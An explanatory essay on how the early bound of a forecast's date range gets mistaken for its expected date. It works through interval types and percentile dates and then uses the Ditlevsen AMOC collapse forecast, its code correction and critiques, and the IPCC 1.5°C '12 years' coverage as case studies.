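# How the ends of a forecast's date range get mistaken for its expected date

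## What a range of dates says

Forecasters seldom know enough to name one date for an event, so many give a range instead, with an early bound, a late bound and a probability attached. For example, *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) gives a 95% confidence range of 2037–2109 for the collapse of a major system of Atlantic currents. Someone repeating this forecast can easily turn it into "scientists expect the currents to collapse in 2037".

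That sentence is wrong, though every number in it comes from the forecast. If a range has a 95% chance of containing the date, and the other 5% is split evenly between earlier and later dates, the event has only a 2.5% chance of happening by the early bound. A reader who takes the early bound for the expected date is relying on a date that the forecaster thought was almost certainly too soon.

### What the 95% is a chance of

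Even the 2.5% depends on what kind of interval the forecaster computed. Research papers mostly use confidence intervals. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) defines a 95% confidence interval as one produced by a procedure that, over many repeated samples, would give intervals containing the true value 95% of the time. On the standard theory, the 95% is the procedure's success rate, not the chance that a particular computed interval contains the true value. Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who worked out that theory in the 1930s, asked whether it could be read as that chance and replied that the answer was "obviously in the negative".

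A procedure's confidence level can differ greatly from the probability that a particular interval contains the true value. Morey and colleagues illustrate this with a lost submarine, ten metres long, with a rescue hatch exactly halfway along. Two bubbles rise from random points on the hull, and the rescuers take the stretch between them as their interval. The bubbles come up on opposite sides of the hatch half the time, so this is a 50% confidence procedure. If the bubbles surface nine metres apart, they must have come from near the two ends, so the hatch certainly lies between them. If they surface half a metre apart, only about 5% of such intervals contain the hatch. Both are correctly labelled 50% confidence intervals, but the rescuers can't use that figure to judge how likely either one is to contain the hatch.

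Lee (2026), in *Confidence as Forecast*, does not accept Neyman's refusal and asks what probability a person should give that one particular interval contains the true value, if the answer will be scored. If the scoring rewards honest probabilities, the best constant answer is the confidence level. For the submarine, always answering "the hatch is in there" has an expected penalty of 0.5 on the Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and outcome), against 0.25 for always answering 50%. Lee agrees that the answer should change when the width of the interval carries information, so for a stretch 2.5 metres wide it should be about 33%. The disagreement is therefore about whether the confidence level is a fair default when nothing else is known. Lee's argument seems sound on that point, but it helps a reader of dated forecasts less than it appears to, because it supports a bet on the interval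 only if the model behind the interval is right and no other evidence bears on the question. For a forecast about climate or technology, there is usually a good deal of other evidence.

Researchers often interpret confidence intervals in the way Neyman ruled out. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 12 studies in which over 5,700 students, researchers and clinicians interpreted confidence intervals. A common mistake was to read 95% as the chance that the true value lies inside the interval, and senior people did not reliably do better. In one survey, whose questions later studies have reused, only about 2% of 562 Dutch students and researchers rejected all six statements that the survey counted as false. That figure probably exaggerates the confusion, because one of the six statements was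 that we can be "95% confident" that the true value lies inside the interval, and some advocates of confidence intervals use that wording.

A 95% credible interval does have a 95% probability of containing the true value. To make one, the forecaster starts with a prior distribution, which states how probable each value seemed before the data came in, and updates it on the data under some model. The interval covers 95% of the resulting probability. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland et al., 2016) explains that this calculation needs every assumption behind a confidence interval, plus further assumptions. Two forecasters with the same data but different priors can reach different credible intervals without either having made a mistake. A range that an expert gives from judgement alone is best treated as a credible interval, because it has no sampling procedure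 behind it and its 95% can only be a degree of belief.

Confidence and credible intervals usually concern a fixed quantity that nobody observes directly, such as a model parameter. The date of an event is a future observation, and Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, prefers to call a range for such a value a prediction interval. Because the value is still undetermined when the forecaster writes, it makes sense to attach a probability to the range. For example, ten thousand rolls of a die give a very precise estimate of its average, around 3.5, but the next roll can still be anything from 1 to 6. In the Atlantic case, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen estimated when a stable state disappears in their model, but random fluctuations can make the actual collapse happen earlier.

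A forecaster can say "there is a 95% chance that it happens between these dates" only if the range is for the event's own date and the 95% is a probability given some model or set of beliefs. A credible interval for the date meets both conditions. So does a prediction interval on Chatfield's account, as long as the model holds. Strictly, though, if the forecaster fitted the model to data without a prior, the 95% is again a success rate, this time over repeated samples and repeated futures. A confidence interval for a model parameter meets neither condition.

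Even where the sentence is permitted, the 95% is somewhat doubtful. Chatfield reports that prediction intervals tend to be too narrow because models fit the past better than they forecast the future, the forecaster may have picked the wrong model, and the world changes. Ranges based on judgement also tend to be too narrow. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* (Rinne and Mazzocco, 2013) describes earlier work by Teigen and Jorgensen, who asked people for ranges that would contain an unknown quantity with, say, 90% confidence. The same people later put the chance that their own ranges contained it at only around 50%.

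### One forecast, several dates

Even if the 95% is a probability about the event, a reader doesn't know where inside the range the event is likely to fall. Knowing that requires a probability distribution, which assigns a chance to every year (or day) the event could happen.

Rinne and Mazzocco give the example of a town that averages 30 inches of rain a year, with a 95% chance that any year's total is within 12 inches of that average. If rainfall follows a bell curve, there is a 68% chance that the total is within 6 inches of the average. Cutting two inches off each end of the 95% range lowers the probability only to 90%. Very little probability lies near the ends, which is one reason an end represents the whole range poorly.

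Arrival dates are usually lopsided in a way that rainfall isn't, because an event that hasn't happened yet can't happen before today but can be decades late. Chatfield advises forecasters to check for lopsidedness before using the standard formula, which puts the two bounds equally far from the central forecast.

In an invented forecast, the waiting time from the start of 2027 is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, with a median of 12 years and a log standard deviation of 0.9. The waiting time is symmetrical in ratios, so a wait of less than half the median (6 years) is as likely as a wait of more than twice the median (24 years), at about 22% each.

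Adding up the chances of successive years gives the cumulative probability, the chance that the event has happened by some date. This is often confused with the chance that it happens in a particular year. In this forecast, the chance that the event happens *in* 2030 is about 5%. The chance that it has happened *by* the end of 2030 is about 11%, because that also counts 2027, 2028 and 2029. "By 2030" is ambiguous even when the writer means it cumulatively, since it could mean by the first day of the year, and the chance of that is 6%.

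A percentile date is the date by which the cumulative probability of the event reaches a chosen level. For this curve the wait is 12 × e^(0.9z) years, where z is the matching point on a standard bell curve: −1.28 for the 10th percentile, 0 for the 50th and 1.28 for the 90th. The 50th percentile date is the median, and the event is as likely to come before it as after it. The mode, where the curve peaks, is 12 × e^(−0.81), or 5.3 years. The mean is the average of all possible waits, weighted by their probabilities, which is 12 × e^(0.405), or 18 years.

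| Summary | Date | Chance that the event has happened by then | Chance in the following twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile date | late 2030 | 10% | 5.4% |
| Mode | spring 2032 | 18% | 5.5% |
| Median date | start of 2039 | 50% | 3.5% |
| Mean | start of 2045 | 67% | 2.1% |
| 90th percentile date | start of 2065 | 90% | 0.5% |

A journalist could accurately call 2032 "the most likely year", because no other single year has a higher chance. But the phrase will mislead almost anyone who plans by it, because the chance that the event happens in 2032 is only about 5.5%, and there is an 82% chance that it happens after the curve peaks.

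The 10th percentile date is a worse substitute for the expected date. Someone who treats late 2030 as the expected date and prepares for the event to happen in the year after that is preparing for an outcome that has about a 5% chance. There is about an 85% chance that the event happens later than that.

The mean has the opposite fault, because a few very long waits make it later. The slowest tenth of outcomes, those after the start of 2065, account for more than a third of the 18-year average. There is a two-in-three chance that the event has happened by the mean date. The midpoint between the 10th and 90th percentile dates is also too late. It falls around the end of 2047, by which time the chance of arrival is 73%.

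The early bound also depends on how wide a range the forecaster chooses to publish. This forecast's 50% range runs from the middle of 2033 to the start of 2049, its 80% range from late 2030 to the start of 2065, and its 95% range from early 2029 to the start of 2097. The forecaster believes the same thing in all three cases, but a headline writer who reports only the first date will announce 2033, 2030 or 2029.

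### When the event may never happen

So far the invented forecast has left out the possibility that the event never happens, which can't be ruled out for many events. If "never" is given a 20% chance and the curve keeps its shape for the remaining 80%, the chance of arrival by any given date falls by a fifth.

The median date is now the date by which the old curve reached 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That takes 16 years rather than 12, so the median moves from the start of 2039 to about 2043. The modal year is still 2032, but its probability is lower. There is no longer a 90th percentile date, because the chance of arrival never gets above 80%.

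The forecast also has no mean date if the event might never happen, because an average needs a number for every outcome and "never" has none. Counting "never" as an infinite wait makes the average infinite, even if the chance of "never" is tiny. A forecaster can still give a mean date by assuming that the event happens eventually, which again gives the start of 2045. But the forecaster then has to state that assumption with the date, and people can easily drop it when they shorten the sentence. The median date still exists unless the chance of "never" is above 50%.

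The early end of the range, the 10th percentile date, moves by only about six months, from late 2030 to the spring of 2031, while the median moves four years. Two forecasters can therefore disagree sharply about whether an event will ever happen and still give nearly the same early date, so a report that quotes only that date leaves out most of their disagreement.

"The expected date" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer names the statistic. In probability theory, the expected value is the mean. In ordinary speech, an expected date is one around which people think the event will probably happen, and a forecast as spread out as this one may have no such date. If the event is certain to happen eventually, a writer could defend 2032, 2039 or 2045 as the expected date. If there is a 20% chance that it never happens, the writer could defend 2032 or 2043, but there is no mean date.

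## Tracing a reported date back to its forecast

A reader who meets a date in the news usually can't tell which statistic it is without going back to the forecast. Six steps are normally enough:

1. Find the sentence in the original forecast that the date came from.
2. Identify the event.
3. Identify the statistic, which may be an early bound, a median date or something else.
4. List the conditions that the forecast depends on.
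5. Look for corrections and published criticism.
6. Restate the claim with all of this in it.

The Atlantic forecast is a useful example because people made mistakes at several of these steps. Climate researcher Peter Ditlevsen and statistician Susanne Ditlevsen, both at the University of Copenhagen, published it in *Nature Communications* in July 2023. It concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), which carries warm water north. The original article gave a range of 2025–2095, with a central estimate of 2057, and the 2023 news stories used those numbers. The range of 2037–2109 is a later correction.

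### From the headline to the original sentence

A week later, an article in The Conversation collected some of the headlines, including "Gulf Stream could collapse as early as 2025, study suggests". The *New York Post* ran "Be very worried: Gulf Stream collapse could spark global chaos by 2025". In its headline, CNN described the currents as "heading for a collapse" but gave no date.

None of these headlines says that the currents will collapse in 2025. "As early as 2025" presents the year as the start of a range, but omits how unlikely a collapse that early is. "By 2025" makes the same year a deadline, so the collapse has to come at or before the first date in the range. The *Post* kept "could", but applied it to the chaos and took the collapse for granted. However readers interpret "could", the *Post*'s headline is further from the forecast than "as early as 2025" is.

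Journalists could find the 2025 date in the press release from Springer Nature, the journal's publisher, without reading the paper. Scimex's *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050* reproduces the release. The release's headline has "mid-century", but its first sentence adds "or potentially any time from 2025 onwards", and it later gives the range for the collapse as "as early as 2025 and no later than 2095". The World Climate Research Programme repeated the phrase about 2025 onwards in its own notice.

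The headlines also turned the central estimate into a deadline. "Around mid-century" in the paper's abstract became "by mid-century" in the release's headline and "by 2050" in Scimex's own headline. The 2050 deadline is seven years before the central estimate.

"No later than 2095" is probably the worst phrase in the release, because it turns the late bound into a guarantee. The oceanographer Penny Holliday called that sentence one of two inaccurate statements in a release she otherwise thought fair (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to paper warning of a collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*). Levke Caesar, a climate researcher at the University of Bremen, likewise told a Danish newspaper that nobody should read the study as claiming that the currents will collapse by 2095 at the latest (Harmsen 2023, *The climate scientist's dilemma*).

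The reported date comes from a sentence in the paper's introduction. In the current version, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen write that a transition is "most likely to occur around 2037–2109 (95% confidence interval)"; the original range was 2025–2095. The journal's *Peer Review File* (2023) shows why the abstract has no range. The submitted abstract had "around the year 2057". A reviewer objected that this was too precise and "invites misleading headlines", and suggested a range instead. The Ditlevsens put "around mid-century" in the abstract and the range in the main text. The reviewer's worry was reasonable, but headline writers used the early end of the range instead.

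The early bound was also one of the least stable numbers in the forecast. The 95% interval was 2034–2128 in the Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen preprint of April 2023, 2021–2079 in their reply to the reviewers, and 2025–2095 in the published article. The central estimate was 2057 in all three.

### The event, the statistic and the conditions

The event is the passing of a tipping point in a model. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen describe the strength of the circulation, X, with the equation

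dX = −(A(X − m)² + λ)dt + σdB

Here σdB is random noise, A and m are constants, and λ stands for whatever is pushing the currents towards collapse. While λ is below zero, the circulation returns to a stable state after a disturbance. As λ rises towards zero, the pull back to that state weakens, so fluctuations get larger and last longer. At zero the stable state disappears, and the Ditlevsens estimate the date when this happens.

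That falls short of "global chaos". Tim Lenton, a tipping-point researcher at the University of Exeter, told the Science Media Centre that the collapse would take time to unfold after the tipping point, as it took about a decade in past cases and takes up to a century in some models. The Ditlevsens accept that the collapse might be only partial. The event is also not a collapse of the Gulf Stream, which, as Harmsen points out, is driven by the wind and isn't about to stop. For the *Post*'s headline to come true, the tipping point would have to come by the very start of the range and the consequences would have to follow almost at once.

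The statistic behind 2057 is harder to identify. This central estimate comes from maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed record most probable. The method doesn't assign probabilities to dates, so 2057 was neither the median date nor the most likely year, although many reports described it as the most likely.

To get the interval, the Ditlevsens simulated 1,000 artificial temperature records from the fitted model, estimated the tipping date again from each, and took the range that held 95% of the estimates. Every simulation had the same tipping date built into it and only the estimates varied, so the interval measures how much the estimate would scatter if the fitted model were true. *Wired*, as quoted in the University of Copenhagen's *Still debate about Ditlevsen's AMOC research* (2024), wrongly reported that the currents tipped between 2025 and 2095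 in 95% of the simulations. An error band around a fitted parameter can start in the past, though a forecast of a future event normally would not. That is how a draft could have an early bound of 2021, which had already passed when the article came out.

The year 2025 was the early bound of a confidence interval for a model parameter, not a year by which a transition had a 2.5% chance of happening. Reporters were only partly to blame for missing this, because the paper describes the interval as the period when a transition is "most likely".

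The forecast's conditions matter at least as much as its interval. The abstract makes the estimate depend on "the current scenario of future emissions", but the model doesn't include emissions. Instead, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen assume that λ has risen in a straight line since 1924 and will continue to do so. They defend this as the simplest assumption when the driver is unknown, and add that the logarithm of atmospheric carbon dioxide, which governs its warming effect, has also risen almost linearly. One of the journal's reviewers also thought the assumption reasonable, but said in the *Peer Review File* that both the date and the interval depended on it and that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had a responsibility to be more open about this.

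The forecast also depends on sea-surface temperature being a reliable stand-in for the currents. Continuous measurements of the circulation began only in 2004, so the Ditlevsens used temperatures from 1870 to 2020 in a patch of the North Atlantic that should warm less than the rest of the ocean if the circulation weakens. To remove the effect of global warming, they subtracted twice the global average change. Holliday noted that researchers more often subtract it once. The headline interval does not account for this choice, although in the corrected article, subtracting it once moves the central estimate from 2065 to 2123 and the 95% interval to 2075–2288.

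Finally, the model has to be roughly right about the ocean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the United Nations, considers a collapse this century very unlikely, with medium confidence. The Ditlevsens reply that the climate models behind that assessment are biased towards a stable circulation. Jochem Marotzke of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology told the Science Media Centre that the paper's mathematics was solid, but that the more comprehensive climate models do not show the kind of tipping point its central equation assumes.

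### The correction

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2025), in *Author Correction*, report two errors in their code. One affected only a check of how well the model fits. The other was in the last step of estimating the tipping date, where the code partly used the wrong month's observation. Fixing it changes the estimate by eight years.

The notice omits the direction of the change and the new interval, so a reader has to find them in the corrected article. The central estimate is now 2065, and the early bound has moved from 2025 to 2037. The original article also supported its date with a simpler method, which extrapolates the trend in the fluctuations. That method still gives 2057, so the two methods no longer give the same year.

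The journal published the correction on 21 August 2025, but Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2024) had publicly archived the corrected code in *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* on 13 September 2024. During the eleven months between, anyone who checked only the journal would have found the old interval. The journal has since replaced the numbers in the article and moved the original version to a supplement. Anyone who now follows a link from a 2023 news story will find 2037 where the story has 2025, and could wrongly conclude that the journalist made the date up.

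### A fault in the interval itself

Correcting the code left open whether a 95% interval made this way contains the true date 95% of the time. Morr, Boers and colleagues (2026) tested this on the Ditlevsens' model in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse*. They chose a true tipping date, simulated temperature records from it, ran the whole procedure on each record and counted how often the interval contained that date.

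For one set of parameters, with a true date of 3924, the original code never produced an interval that contained the true date. A version without one of the code's restrictions did so about 45% of the time. A date nearly two thousand years away is an extreme test, but the procedure also failed with a true date of 2174. In about 15% of those runs, the interval began no later than 2037 and ended no later than 2109, at least 65 years before the true date. Those misses alone are about three times the permitted 5%. The bias seems to shrink when the true parameters are close to the ones that the Ditlevsens estimated, but that isn't much comfort because nobody knows the true parameters.

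Morr and colleagues trace the problem mainly to a penalty in the estimation. The calculation becomes unstable when the constant A is very small, so the Ditlevsens penalized small values of A. In the simulations, small values of A tend to go with late tipping dates, so the penalty also suppresses late dates, both in the fit to the real record and in the fits to the 1,000 simulated ones. The code also treated any value of A below 0.1 as 0.1.

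The critics then analysed the same temperature record in other ways. Their Bayesian analyses replace the penalty with an explicit prior for A:

| Analysis | Central date | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, corrected | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| No penalty, original code | not given | 2042–2834 |
| No penalty, revised code | not given | 2042–5108 |
| Bayesian, with the penalty used as the prior | 2065 (median) | 2039–2109 |
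| Bayesian, every A from 0.1 to 10 equally probable beforehand | 2110 (median) | 2050–2350 |
| Bayesian, weak prior on A, revised code | 2122 (median) | 2055–2512 |

When the penalty serves as the prior, the Bayesian analysis almost reproduces the Ditlevsens' interval. With the weaker prior that the critics prefer, the median date is 57 years later and the range widens from 72 years to nearly 800. The late bound therefore depends heavily on the penalty, a technical choice that the Ditlevsens mention only in the supplement. The early bound moves only from 2037 to 2042 without the penalty, so an "as early as" headline would look much the same under either analysis.

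The Bayesian ranges also depend on assumptions as well as data. Morr and colleagues kept the assumption that the currents will tip at some point, and had to limit the time until tipping to 10,000 years. Their median of 2122 is conditional on tipping happening, and they do not offer it as a better forecast.

They got a more damaging result by relaxing that assumption, replacing the equation with a slightly more flexible one that allows a tipping point but doesn't require it. The new equation fitted the record at least as well, and its best fit showed a smooth weakening with no tipping. They then simulated records from this version and applied the Ditlevsens' method to them, which produced tipping dates clustered around the middle of this century. If the method gives a mid-century date even for currents that never tip, getting such a date from the real record is weak evidence that the real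 currents will tip.

Niklas Boers, one of the critics, had rejected the estimate when it came out in 2023, before the team started this work. But the team got the details of the procedure from the Ditlevsens, checked with them that it had understood what the interval was meant to do, and reproduced the published size of the penalty, so to that extent the simulations look sound. Morr and colleagues claim that the temperature record can't date a collapse of the AMOC. They don't deny that the AMOC could collapse or that it has already lost stability.

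Comparing a story with its source can reveal that someone has used the early bound as the expected date, as the headlines did, but it can't reveal that the range itself is wrong. A reporter in July 2023 could have accurately written that a statistical model put the tipping point around 2057, with a 95% confidence interval of 2025–2095, if the trend since 1924 continued. That story would still have passed on the effects of a coding error and an interval that was probably far too narrow.

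The restated claim should be something like this: "From sea-surface temperatures, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen estimate that the Atlantic overturning will pass a tipping point around 2065 (95% confidence interval 2037–2109), if their model is right and the trend since 1924 continues. Other researchers find that the same model and data allow dates centuries later, and that a model with no tipping point fits the data equally well." This is too long for a headline, but a shorter version that gives a date should also mention the dispute.

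### Alarmist or too muted

Some critics thought the 2023 coverage was alarmist. The writer in The Conversation, who had helped write the IPCC's 2007 report, called the headlines a textbook example of how not to communicate climate science, because fear persuades people that nothing can be done. He also cited the IPCC's view that an abrupt collapse this century is very unlikely. That objection is to the forecast more than the reporting, and would apply equally to an accurate headline about mid-century.

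In *Careless climate reporting could have unintended consequences*, Domensino discusses only the news coverage. He says many outlets led with mid-century, while others led with 2025 and left the explanation for further down. He fears that people who expect a collapse in 2025 will trust climate science less when it doesn't happen. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence of what readers believed. He also misstates the range as 2050 plus or minus 45 years, which would make it start in 2005 rather than 2025.

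The media-criticism group FAIR made the opposite complaint in a review published by Common Dreams, arguing that the study deserved more prominent coverage. The *Wall Street Journal* had not covered it, and the *Washington Post* had put it on page 12. FAIR found only two US newspapers with the story on the front page, the *New York Times* and the Charleston *Post and Courier*, and neither connected it to any particular policy. FAIR begins its argument with a collapse that might be two years away, so it also relies on the early end of the date range. The argument would work without that date, because a serious chance of collapse around mid-century would also be front-page news.

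The two complaints are compatible, since a newspaper can give a story too little space and also lead with the wrong date. The complaint about 2025 is easier to check because the study never gave that year as its estimate. How much space the story deserved depends on how much weight an editor should give to one disputed study.

The Ditlevsens partly agreed with the first complaint. By early August 2023 they had spoken to more than 70 journalists, and Peter Ditlevsen told Harmsen that they were "a bit sad about 2025". Susanne Ditlevsen thought that people had also taken 2057 too literally, given how uncertain the calculations were. She still defended publishing a date from imperfect data, arguing that nobody can measure the currents of the past and that the issue is too important to wait for really good measurements. Morr and colleagues disagree. They want researchers to keep such dates away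 from the public and policymakers, who could mistake them for reliable knowledge.

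## Telling apart the ways a range becomes a single date

The 2023 headlines about the Atlantic currents went wrong in more than one way: "by 2025" misused the early end of the range, and the press release's "no later than 2095" misused the late end. A reader can usually tell what has changed by putting the repeated sentence next to the original. It helps to look for five kinds of change:

| Change | Sign |
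|---|---|
| Early bound stated as the expected date | The repeated date is the first one in the original range, and the last one is missing |
| Late bound stated as a guarantee or deadline | "Will", "by" or "no later than" goes with the last date, although the original left some chance of a later one |
| Central estimate stated as certain | The original has "about" or "around" and a range, and the repetition has one bare number |
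| Condition dropped | The original has an "if", or covers only certain scenarios, and the repetition doesn't |
| One quantity taken for another | The number is the same, but it now describes something else |

One sentence can contain several of these mistakes. Clear examples, such as the ones below, show that people make them, but not how often. To measure that, someone would have to collect all the stories about a forecast, including the accurate ones, and count the mistakes.

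### The range for 1.5°C

In October 2018 the IPCC published *Global Warming of 1.5 ºC*, a special report on warming of 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, the limit that governments had agreed in Paris to aim for. In its summary for policymakers, Allen, Babiker and colleagues (2018) wrote that warming is "likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052" if it continues at the current rate. In IPCC reports "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, so there is up to a one-in-three chance that the date falls outside the range. If that chance is split evenly between the two sides, the chance of reaching 1.5°C before 2030 is at most about 17%.

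Myles Allen, an Oxford climate scientist and a lead author of the report, later explained the dates to climate protesters in *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric* (Allen, 2019). He wrote that the world had just passed 1°C and was warming by slightly more than 0.2°C per decade, which would take it to 1.5°C around 2040. The 2030 date requires both numbers to be worse than these best estimates. Warming might already have been 1.2°C, with a rate of 0.25°C per decade, and the remaining 0.3°C would then take 12 years.

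CNN's story about the report gave the early date, 2030, but left out the later one, 2052. The version on CBS News, *Planet Has Only Until 2030 To Stem Catastrophic Climate Change, Experts Warn*, says the planet "will reach the crucial threshold" of 1.5°C "by as early as 2030", whereas the report said "likely". The next sentence roughly keeps the report's condition by tying the date to current levels of greenhouse gases.

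Other outlets ran the same opening paragraphs under different headlines. WMAR, a Baltimore television station, used *Catastrophic climate change could happen in 2030*, while a Tucson news site ran *'Life-or-death' warning* (Miller, Croft and Mackintosh, 2018), which gave "just 11 years" to avoid catastrophe. WMAR's headline makes 2030 the date of the catastrophe, while the CBS News headline makes it the deadline for preventing one. Anyone counting misreadings would therefore have to decide whether to count these as one story or three.

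Two scientists reviewed the CNN story in Science Feedback's *CNN accurately covers latest IPCC report* (2019), and neither objected to the date. One called the story a "very accurate summary" of some key aspects, and the other found nothing contentious in it. Their assessments seem fair for most of the story, including its emissions figures. But a reviewer who checks each sentence for errors can easily overlook an omitted date.

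The late bound became a guarantee in a magazine story that quoted both dates. Dengler (2018), in *Dire New UN Climate Change Report Says Earth Has 12 Years*, wrote that the IPCC was "highly confident the world will reach those levels between 2030 and 2052". The IPCC had said only that the date was likely to be in that range, and used "high confidence" to describe how well the evidence supported that statement. Without "likely", a reader would conclude that the world is nearly certain to reach 1.5°C by 2052. This mistake is milder than "no later than 2095" and harder to notice, because both dates are correct.

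Dengler also turned central estimates into exact requirements. For scenarios in which warming never exceeds 1.5°C, or exceeds it by less than 0.1°C, Allen and colleagues reported that carbon dioxide emissions fall "by about 45%" from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero "around 2050". They also gave ranges covering the middle half of the scenarios, which were 40–60% for the cut and 2045–2055 for net zero. Dengler wrote that emissions "must decline by 45 percent" within 12 years and reach zero by 2050. But a quarter of the scenarios reach net zero after 2055, so 2050 isn't a cut-off. The loss is small for a short news story, and including both ranges would have made it hard to read, but keeping "about" and "around" would have added only two words.

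### Where "12 years" came from

The best-known version of the 2018 report is the slogan that the world has 12 years to act on climate change. On the day the report came out, *The Guardian* ran *We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN* (Watts, 2018), which began with a warning that there were "only a dozen years" to keep warming to 1.5°C. The number changed as it spread. Besides the "11 years" in Tucson, a Carbon Brief press round-up quotes a story giving the world "barely 10 years" to get climate change under control.

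There are two accounts of where the 12 came from. In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) write that the rhetoric "originates" in the range 2030–2052, which is 12 to 34 years from 2018. If so, the slogan presents the early end of the range as a deadline.

Inside Climate News' *What Does ’12 Years to Act on Climate Change’ (Now 11 Years)* instead traces the "12 years" to the emissions scenarios, in which emissions fall by about 45% by 2030. Scott Denning, an atmospheric scientist at Colorado State University, told the website that scientists worked out how much carbon dioxide would produce a given amount of warming, and then how quickly emissions would have to fall to stay within that amount. He said people summarized the result as "emissions have to fall by half in a decade", and then oversimplified it to "12 years left".

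We can't tell from the arithmetic which route produced the 12-year figure, because the IPCC's range starts in 2030 and the scenarios also use 2030 as a milestone, so either one alone would have given 12 years.

The wording is more informative. "12 years to limit" and "12 years to take action" are about what people should do, which fits the emissions scenarios better than a forecast of when warming will reach some level. Dengler's story ties the 12 years to the 45% cut, not to the range. But CNN's text gives 2030 as the early date for reaching 1.5°C, and its headline uses 2030 as the deadline. So "12 years to act" probably comes more from the emissions scenarios, and "catastrophe in 2030" from the early end of the range. Asayama and colleagues state the first origin as fact, but neither they nor Inside Climate News show which sentence the headline writers used.

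The origin matters because the two misreadings are wrong in opposite directions. 2030 is about ten years earlier than Allen's best estimate for reaching 1.5°C, but it is far too late to start acting, because in those scenarios emissions have already fallen by nearly half by then. Allen rejects both readings and adds that even those scenarios have only a one-in-two to two-in-three chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C, so meeting the 2030 milestone would not guarantee success. Glen Peters, a climate policy researcher in Oslo, told Inside Climate News that "we have already missed the deadline", because cuts should have started decades earlier.

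The slogan also changed the event from reaching 1.5°C, in the IPCC's range, to "catastrophe", in *The Guardian*'s headline. In August 2019 the US senator Bernie Sanders said there were "less than 11 years left" to transform the energy system if the planet was to stay "healthy and habitable". Allen wrote that the IPCC draws no boundary at 1.5°C with disaster beyond it, and that another quarter of a degree by 2030 would not feel like Armageddon to most of the teenagers then on strike. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) describe this as a wider problem in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, arguing that talk of tipping points encourages people to confuse thresholds in the climate itself with temperature targets, which governments chose largely from evidence about harm and what societies care about.

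Newer estimates have moved closer to 2030. The Japan Times (2023) reported in March of that year that the IPCC now expected 1.5°C around "the first half of the 2030s". More recently, in the New Zealand Science Media Centre's *UN Environment Programme*, Sam Dean, a climate scientist at Earth Sciences New Zealand, said that the world would exceed 1.5°C "in the next few years". The 2018 headlines still misreported the 2018 forecast, whose centre was around 2040, but a reader who believed them may have ended up with a more accurate date than one who read the report carefully.

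### A date without its "if"

The IPCC's range assumed that warming would continue at its current rate. Allen and colleagues also wrote that reaching and sustaining net zero carbon dioxide emissions, while the net warming effect of other pollutants declines, would halt human-caused warming over several decades. If governments cut emissions fast enough, the date could therefore be later than 2052, or never come. Leaving out the assumption about the current rate makes the date look inevitable.

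Countdown clocks have this problem. Asayama and colleagues mention two, run by Concordia University in Canada and the Mercator Research Institute in Germany, which count down the seconds until the world has emitted all the carbon dioxide that a given temperature limit allows. The clocks assume that emissions stay at their present level. Lower emissions would slow the countdown, and reaching net zero in time would stop it. Asayama and colleagues wanted the IPCC to challenge the 12-year deadline openly, and criticized the panel and most climate scientists for staying silent. Allen had already challenged the deadline publicly, in an article they cite.

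Sometimes the writer replaces the condition instead of leaving it out. At the COP26 climate talks in November 2021, a draft decision stated that limiting warming "to 1.5 °C by 2100" requires, among other things, a 45% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2030. In *“1.5 °C by 2100” in the draft decision text*, Allen (2021) was concerned by this sentence, and more concerned to hear that delegates had been told the 2018 report supported it.

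The number and the year match the report, but the condition does not. In the report, the 45% cut applies to scenarios that stay at or very close to 1.5°C throughout the century. A world that is at 1.5°C in 2100 could have been much warmer for decades and then cooled by removing carbon dioxide from the air. The draft therefore attached the cut to a looser goal. Someone who checked only the figures would have approved the sentence, so this kind of change is probably the easiest to miss in an official text.

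### The right number for the wrong thing

An April 2026 study of the AMOC by Portmann and colleagues is the clearest case of one quantity becoming another. As climate scientist David Armstrong McKay explains in climatetippingpoints.info's *Is the AMOC closer to collapse than thought?*, they compared climate models with observations and gave more weight to the models that matched best. In a scenario with intermediate emissions, this changed the projected weakening by 2100 from 32 ± 37% to 51 ± 8%, a range of 43% to 59%.

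Channel 4 News reported that scientists "put the chance of a catastrophic slowdown" by the end of the century "at over 50%". But the study's 51% is the size of the slowdown, not its probability. Researchers generally define a collapse as a weakening of about 80%, and the study's range doesn't reach that by 2100. CNN correctly wrote that the AMOC was "on course to slow by more than 50%".

The mistake is understandable because there was also a real probability of about the same size. The oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf had told *The Guardian* that a shutdown was "more than 50%" likely. Armstrong McKay takes this to be Rahmstorf's own judgement, based on this study and others, and thinks Channel 4 confused the two numbers. He links the judgement to a 2025 study that followed some models beyond 2100 and extrapolated from others. It estimated that about 37% of models would eventually collapse with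 intermediate emissions and 70% with high emissions. These percentages are shares of models, not probabilities for the real ocean, and the collapses could come in 2300 or later. A report that gives a probability of collapse by 2100 needs a source that gives both the probability and the date, which the Portmann study does not.

The same thing happens with 1.5°C. Science Feedback notes that *The Guardian*, CNN and the BBC all reported a prediction of a single year above 1.5°C as a breach of the IPCC's threshold. The threshold concerns long-term warming, and climate scientist Zeke Hausfather pointed out that one year above 1.5°C doesn't mean the world has passed the threshold. This confusion makes the date too early, since an unusually hot year can exceed 1.5°C well before the long-term average does.

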